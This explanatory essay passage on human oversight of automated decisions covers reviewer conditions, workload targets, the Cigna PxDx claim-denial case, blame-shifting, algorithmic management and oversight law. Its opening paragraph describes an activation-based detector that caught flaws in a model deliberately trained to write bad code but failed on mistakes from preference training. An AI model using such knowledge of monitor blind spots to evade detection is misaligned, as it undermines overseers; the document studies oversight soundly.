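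The choice of test cases matters as much for these tools as for human reviewers. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier work, researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed code, and a similar detector separated good programs from bad ones almost perfectly, scoring 99.3% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. On mistakes that arose from ordinary preference training, the detector Wen and colleagues tried did little better than guessing. A firm that wants to use AI to check a machine trained on ratings should therefore test the checking tool on that machine's own mistakes, including some that human reviewers accepted.

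## Authority, time, incentives and blame

A reviewer who can recognise a machine's mistakes may still be unable to correct them. Suppose the supermarket's invoice clerk sees that the machine has matched a bill to the wrong delivery. If the payment has already gone out, she is too late to stop it. If her manager judges her by how many matches she clears in an hour, she may let the mistake pass.

### What a reviewer needs besides skill

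Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can reliably reduce a machine's risks only if she meets four conditions.

| Condition | Meaning | How the clerk could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change the outcome | The payment leaves before she sees the match |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation and her options | She cannot open the delivery note |
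| Self-control | She can choose an action and carry it through | She is exhausted after hours of similar matches |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | Her bonus depends on how many matches she clears |

Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, and that she is also effective if she has fitting intentions. A clerk who could easily stop a wrong payment but doesn't care is responsible but ineffective. A clerk whose "reject" button does nothing is neither responsible nor effective, because she has only what they call a pseudo-option.

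How much of each condition a reviewer needs depends on the job. Someone beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone reviewing software's recommendations of university applicants may only need to be able to disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the supplier.

The conditions are almost true by definition, because whenever a reviewer misses a mistake, one can say afterwards that she did not know enough or was not in control of her attention. They therefore cannot predict how many errors she will catch. An organisation still has to measure that, for example by planting errors. The conditions are more useful for choosing a remedy. For example, training will not help a clerk who has no power to stop payments. A stop button could, but only if she can also see the delivery note.

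A single measure can also strengthen one condition and weaken another. Sterz and colleagues expect people who must explain their decisions to pay closer attention. But a reviewer who has to file a report only when she overrides the machine may accept doubtful outputs. Sterz and colleagues also warn of conflicting roles, such as when a personnel manager must both find the best candidates and correct unfair rankings.

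### How a target limits corrections

In an eight-hour day, a reviewer has 9.6 minutes for each case if she has 50 cases, and 58 seconds if she has 500. The shorter time reduces what she can learn about each case and limits how many mistakes she can correct, even if she recognises every one immediately.

Suppose the clerk takes half a minute to approve a match and five minutes to override one, because she has to find the right delivery, change the record and write down her reason. Approving all 500 matches would take 250 of her 480 minutes and leave 230. Each override adds four and a half minutes, so she has time for 51. If the machine has made 100 mistakes, she can correct at most 51% of them. With 50 matches and ten mistakes, the approvals and overrides take 70 minutes, and she can spend the other 410 looking for errors.

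A target for cleared cases also rewards the reviewer for agreeing with the machine, because she could approve ten matches in the time one override takes. Paying her for each override would create the opposite problem, since she could earn more by changing correct matches. It would be safer to set her caseload from the time that careful reviews take, including overrides, and to judge her work on a sample of cases whose correct answers the firm knows.

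In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that time pressure and productivity targets lead officials to accept a system's output routinely instead of scrutinising it, because they lose more by questioning it than they expect to gain. He reports from his own experiments that people increasingly relied on systems that gave them direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. He criticises American policies for addressing whether a person can intervene before a decision takes effect, but not whether her working conditions allow her to judge it.

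### Bulk denials at Cigna

The American health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It checks the codes on a claim against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers each test or treatment medically necessary. If they match, Cigna pays; otherwise the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor the company employs to review claims. Many states require such a review before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds.

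In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had used this method to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. According to the documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At 9.6 minutes each, they would take 48,000 hours, or more than 140 doctors working full time for the two months. A former Cigna doctor said submitting 50 denials together took ten seconds.

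PxDx is a simple matching rule, but Cigna measured the speed of the people who used it and sent medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had handled. The reported costs also suggest why the reviews were so short. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to turn down about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. A full review would have cost more than that, so adding the test made financial sense only if each review was very cheap.

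A patient's records can change the decision on a claim. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a patient's deficiency, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then read his records and found the test necessary. One case does not show how many denials were wrong, and neither would the number of successful appeals. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal. If patients with wrongly denied claims appealed at that rate, 100 wrong denials would lead to about five appeals.

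Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. In a statement, Cigna (2023) describes PxDx as a way to speed up payment for about 50 low-cost procedures, and stresses that the review happens after treatment, so nobody is refused care. It adds that a provider in its network should not bill the patient if Cigna refuses to pay. On a separate page, Cigna says that it automatically pays 94% of the claims in this process, that doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

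These figures are compatible with ProPublica's. If 6% of claims failed the match in 2022, 300,000 denials would come from about five million claims. But the share of claims that Cigna pays automatically doesn't show how carefully a doctor examines the rest. Cigna's better argument is that a doctor has little to judge when a claim's diagnosis isn't on the list. That may often be true, but in such cases the doctor's signature adds almost nothing to the software's result, although patients had been told that a doctor would decide.

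Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023 over its insurance plans' promise that a medical director would determine medical necessity. Cigna argued that its process complied because doctors used the software. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California took the patients' allegations as true, as the rules require on a motion to dismiss. It held that the plan's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

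The patients can therefore pursue their claim that Cigna breached its duty to them as administrator of their plans, and a claim under California's unfair competition law. The judge dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. He also found that Cigna had not used PxDx to deny the insurance claims of three of the six patients, since Cigna had submitted evidence of this and the patients had offered none against it.

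The court has not yet decided what Cigna's doctors did. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the patients accuse the doctors of "superficial rubber-stamping". Cigna responds that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate, but gives no other figure there, and says that its doctors checked the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. Another patient left the case under the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August, leaving two of the original six. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed 12 days later, proposes a deadline of 29 October 2026 for those two to apply to represent other patients in a class action. The existing schedule puts the trial in November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

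### Who takes the blame

The letters that refused payment carried a medical director's name, but somebody else at Cigna had chosen the list of diagnoses, the batches and the scorecards. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the risk to people in such positions. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, even with little control over what the machine did. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include Three Mile Island and Air France flight 447.

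In a 2021 essay in Slate, Ben Green and Amba Kak apply the same criticism to the Uber crash in Tempe, where the operator got most of the blame although Uber's engineers had made the car slower to respond. The example only partly fits, because the operator was looking at her phone. She had some control, and so did the managers who had put her in the car alone.

Sterz and colleagues' account can deal with such cases because it allows several people to be responsible for the same outcome. An operator who could have braked is responsible for failing to do so. A manager who knew that operators lost concentration, and could have put a second person in the car, is responsible for that decision. Sterz and colleagues caution that their account is a moral one and that legal definitions of responsibility vary.

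People seem to recognise when they had no real choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Compared with participants who had a meaningful choice, those who did not felt that they had known less and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. But an employer, a court or a newspaper may judge an overseer's part differently from the overseer, particularly if the only record is a log with the overseer's name beside "approved".

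An organisation could make the record fairer by noting who set the caseload, who chose the machine's thresholds and what information the reviewer had on her screen. If a clerk has only 58 seconds to check a payment and approves it wrongly, her manager should have to explain why she had so little time.

### Can oversight rules protect bad systems?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made without any human involvement, while others call for human discretion or "meaningful" review. Green argues that most research shows people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can answer objections by pointing out that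 a person makes the final decision, then blame that person when something goes wrong.

Suppose a benefits agency wants to use software that wrongly marks one honest claimant in five as suspected of fraud. Without reviewers, the agency would probably have to abandon the software. With reviewers, it can call the software a decision aid and use it, even if the reviewers clear only a tenth of the wrongly marked claimants. Eighteen in every hundred honest claimants then remain under suspicion, and the software is in use only because the agency promised a human check.

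Green wants the agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed form of human review works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the system. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, he thinks the agency should not use it even with a human check. He does not propose letting the software decide alone.

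His account of the evidence is too pessimistic for some tasks, such as screening calls in Allegheny County or identifying birds, where people did catch a machine's mistakes. But these exceptions support his demand for evidence, because they show that a reviewer's value varies by task. His remedy could fail in the same way as the rules he criticises if agencies wrote standard justifications that nobody had time to read.

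A human decision-maker can be valuable for reasons other than accuracy. A claimant can ask a named official to explain her decision. An official can show mercy, for instance by accepting a form that arrived late because the claimant was in hospital. Green accepts that justice in individual cases requires human judgement where a decision depends on ethics or context. An official can also stop a process. If she notices that the software has rejected forty claims from the same street in one morning, she can hold the batch while somebody investigates.

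These are good reasons to keep a person, but each depends on the conditions Sterz and colleagues describe. An official cannot explain a decision she never examined, or excuse a late form if the software doesn't show her why it was late. A doctor who submits 50 denials in ten seconds has no time to do either. Officials can also show mercy unequally. Green and Kak cite research in which judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. An agency that gives its staff discretion should therefore check who benefits from it.

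### When software manages the worker

In many warehouses and on delivery and taxi apps, software assigns the work, sets the pace and rates the people who do it. Researchers call this algorithmic management. Kellogg, Valentine and Christin's review *Algorithms at Work* (2020) describes how employers use software to restrict and recommend what workers do, record and rate their performance, and replace or reward them.

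Software that sets workers' routes and times can take away the discretion that made people useful in earlier examples. Suppose it gives a warehouse worker a route and 30 seconds for each item. She sees a pallet blocking the aisle but can't change the route, so she walks around it. The software records her as slow and gives the next worker the same route. At Alibaba, by contrast, researchers used packers' departures from the plan to improve it.

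Workers can do better when software assigns their work. In a field experiment at an Alibaba warehouse, published in 2022, Bai, Dai and colleagues had either a machine or a person give workers their lists of items to pick. Workers who got their lists from the machine thought the process fairer and picked roughly a sixth more items. Workers may reasonably suspect a supervisor of giving easy jobs to friends. The experiment was small and changed only how the work was assigned, so it does not show what happens when software also sets the pace and issues warnings.

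The evidence on injuries is more worrying but harder to interpret. In December 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee reported that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. They also described internal Amazon research that linked a faster pace of work to more injuries. Amazon called the report misleading and the research flawed. Comparing companies cannot isolate the effect of the software, because their warehouses also differ in goods, robots and how fully they report injuries. A better test would vary the pace among similar warehouses and record injuries as well as output.

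Workers' chances of contesting such systems depend largely on local law. Since 2022, California has required large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas in writing, and has barred quotas that prevent them from taking meal, rest or toilet breaks. In Europe, workers have used data protection law. Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers it suspected of fraud, and said its staff had reviewed the decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that this review was little more than symbolic, so the drivers could challenge the deactivations as automated decisions.

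### What the law requires of a reviewer

A law can require only that a person take part in a decision, or it can also set standards for what she does. Washington State's 2020 law on facial recognition requires "meaningful human review" of important decisions, but Green and Kak point out that it defines such review by the reviewer's authority to alter the decision. That covers only the first of the four conditions, so a reviewer with full authority but one second per case could satisfy the definition.

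| Rule | Timing | Requires a person's involvement? | Tests the quality of the review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force since May 2018 | Yes, for many serious decisions | Partly; token involvement does not count |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, for high-risk systems | Oversight must be effective, but there is no pass mark |
| EU Platform Work Directive | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | Yes, for suspensions and dismissals | Partly; it sets conditions for reviewers and requires regular evaluations |
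| California's legislation on AI-only dismissals | 2026 | Yes | A ban on AI-only decisions does not by itself |
| Arizona's HB 2175 | July 2026 | Yes, for medical denials | Yes in principle; the doctor must use independent judgement |

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, but even then she can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. A company could try to get around the word "solely" by adding a person who approves everything. European data protection authorities have said that a token gesture is not enough and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In the Uber judgment, a court applied that approach.

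The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the loophole further in its December 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. A woman whose bank had refused her a loan asked the agency about her score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA could say it only calculated scores, and the bank, which did not have the details of the calculation, could say a person had decided. The court did not specify how much weight a lender must give the score before Article 22 applies.

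Article 14 of the AI Act goes further than Article 22 because it requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Sterz and colleagues explain that this oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so oversight that cannot do this does not meet the standard. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. None of these requirements sets a maximum caseload or a minimum correction rate.

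These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until December 2027, a rejected job applicant in the EU has to rely mainly on the GDPR and on laws against discrimination.

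The Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps such as Uber. A person, not software, must decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can demand an explanation of important decisions and ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their automated systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. The directive comes closer than the other European rules to covering all four conditions. It requires platforms to have enough staff for the work, gives those staff authority to override the software, and protects them from dismissal or other punishment for doing so. How well this works will depend on national laws and who enforces them.

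California's 2026 legislation concerns dismissals that rest on AI alone. An employer could satisfy a rule that only barred such dismissals by having a manager sign each one, as long as nobody examined how the manager reached the decision. A broader bill, which California's governor vetoed in October 2025, would have required more. If an employer relied mainly on software to discipline or dismiss someone, a human reviewer would have had to gather and consider other information, such as the worker's personnel file or a supervisor's evaluation, and so would have had evidence that did not come from the software.

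Arizona's HB 2175 addresses the kind of review in the Cigna case. Before an insurer denies a claim on grounds of medical necessity, a medical director must review it individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. Batches of 50 denials would be hard to defend under that wording. But the law sets no minimum time, and a doctor could open each file for a minute without reading it. To check compliance, a regulator would need to know which records the doctors opened and how long they spent on them. It could also have independent doctors review a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed.
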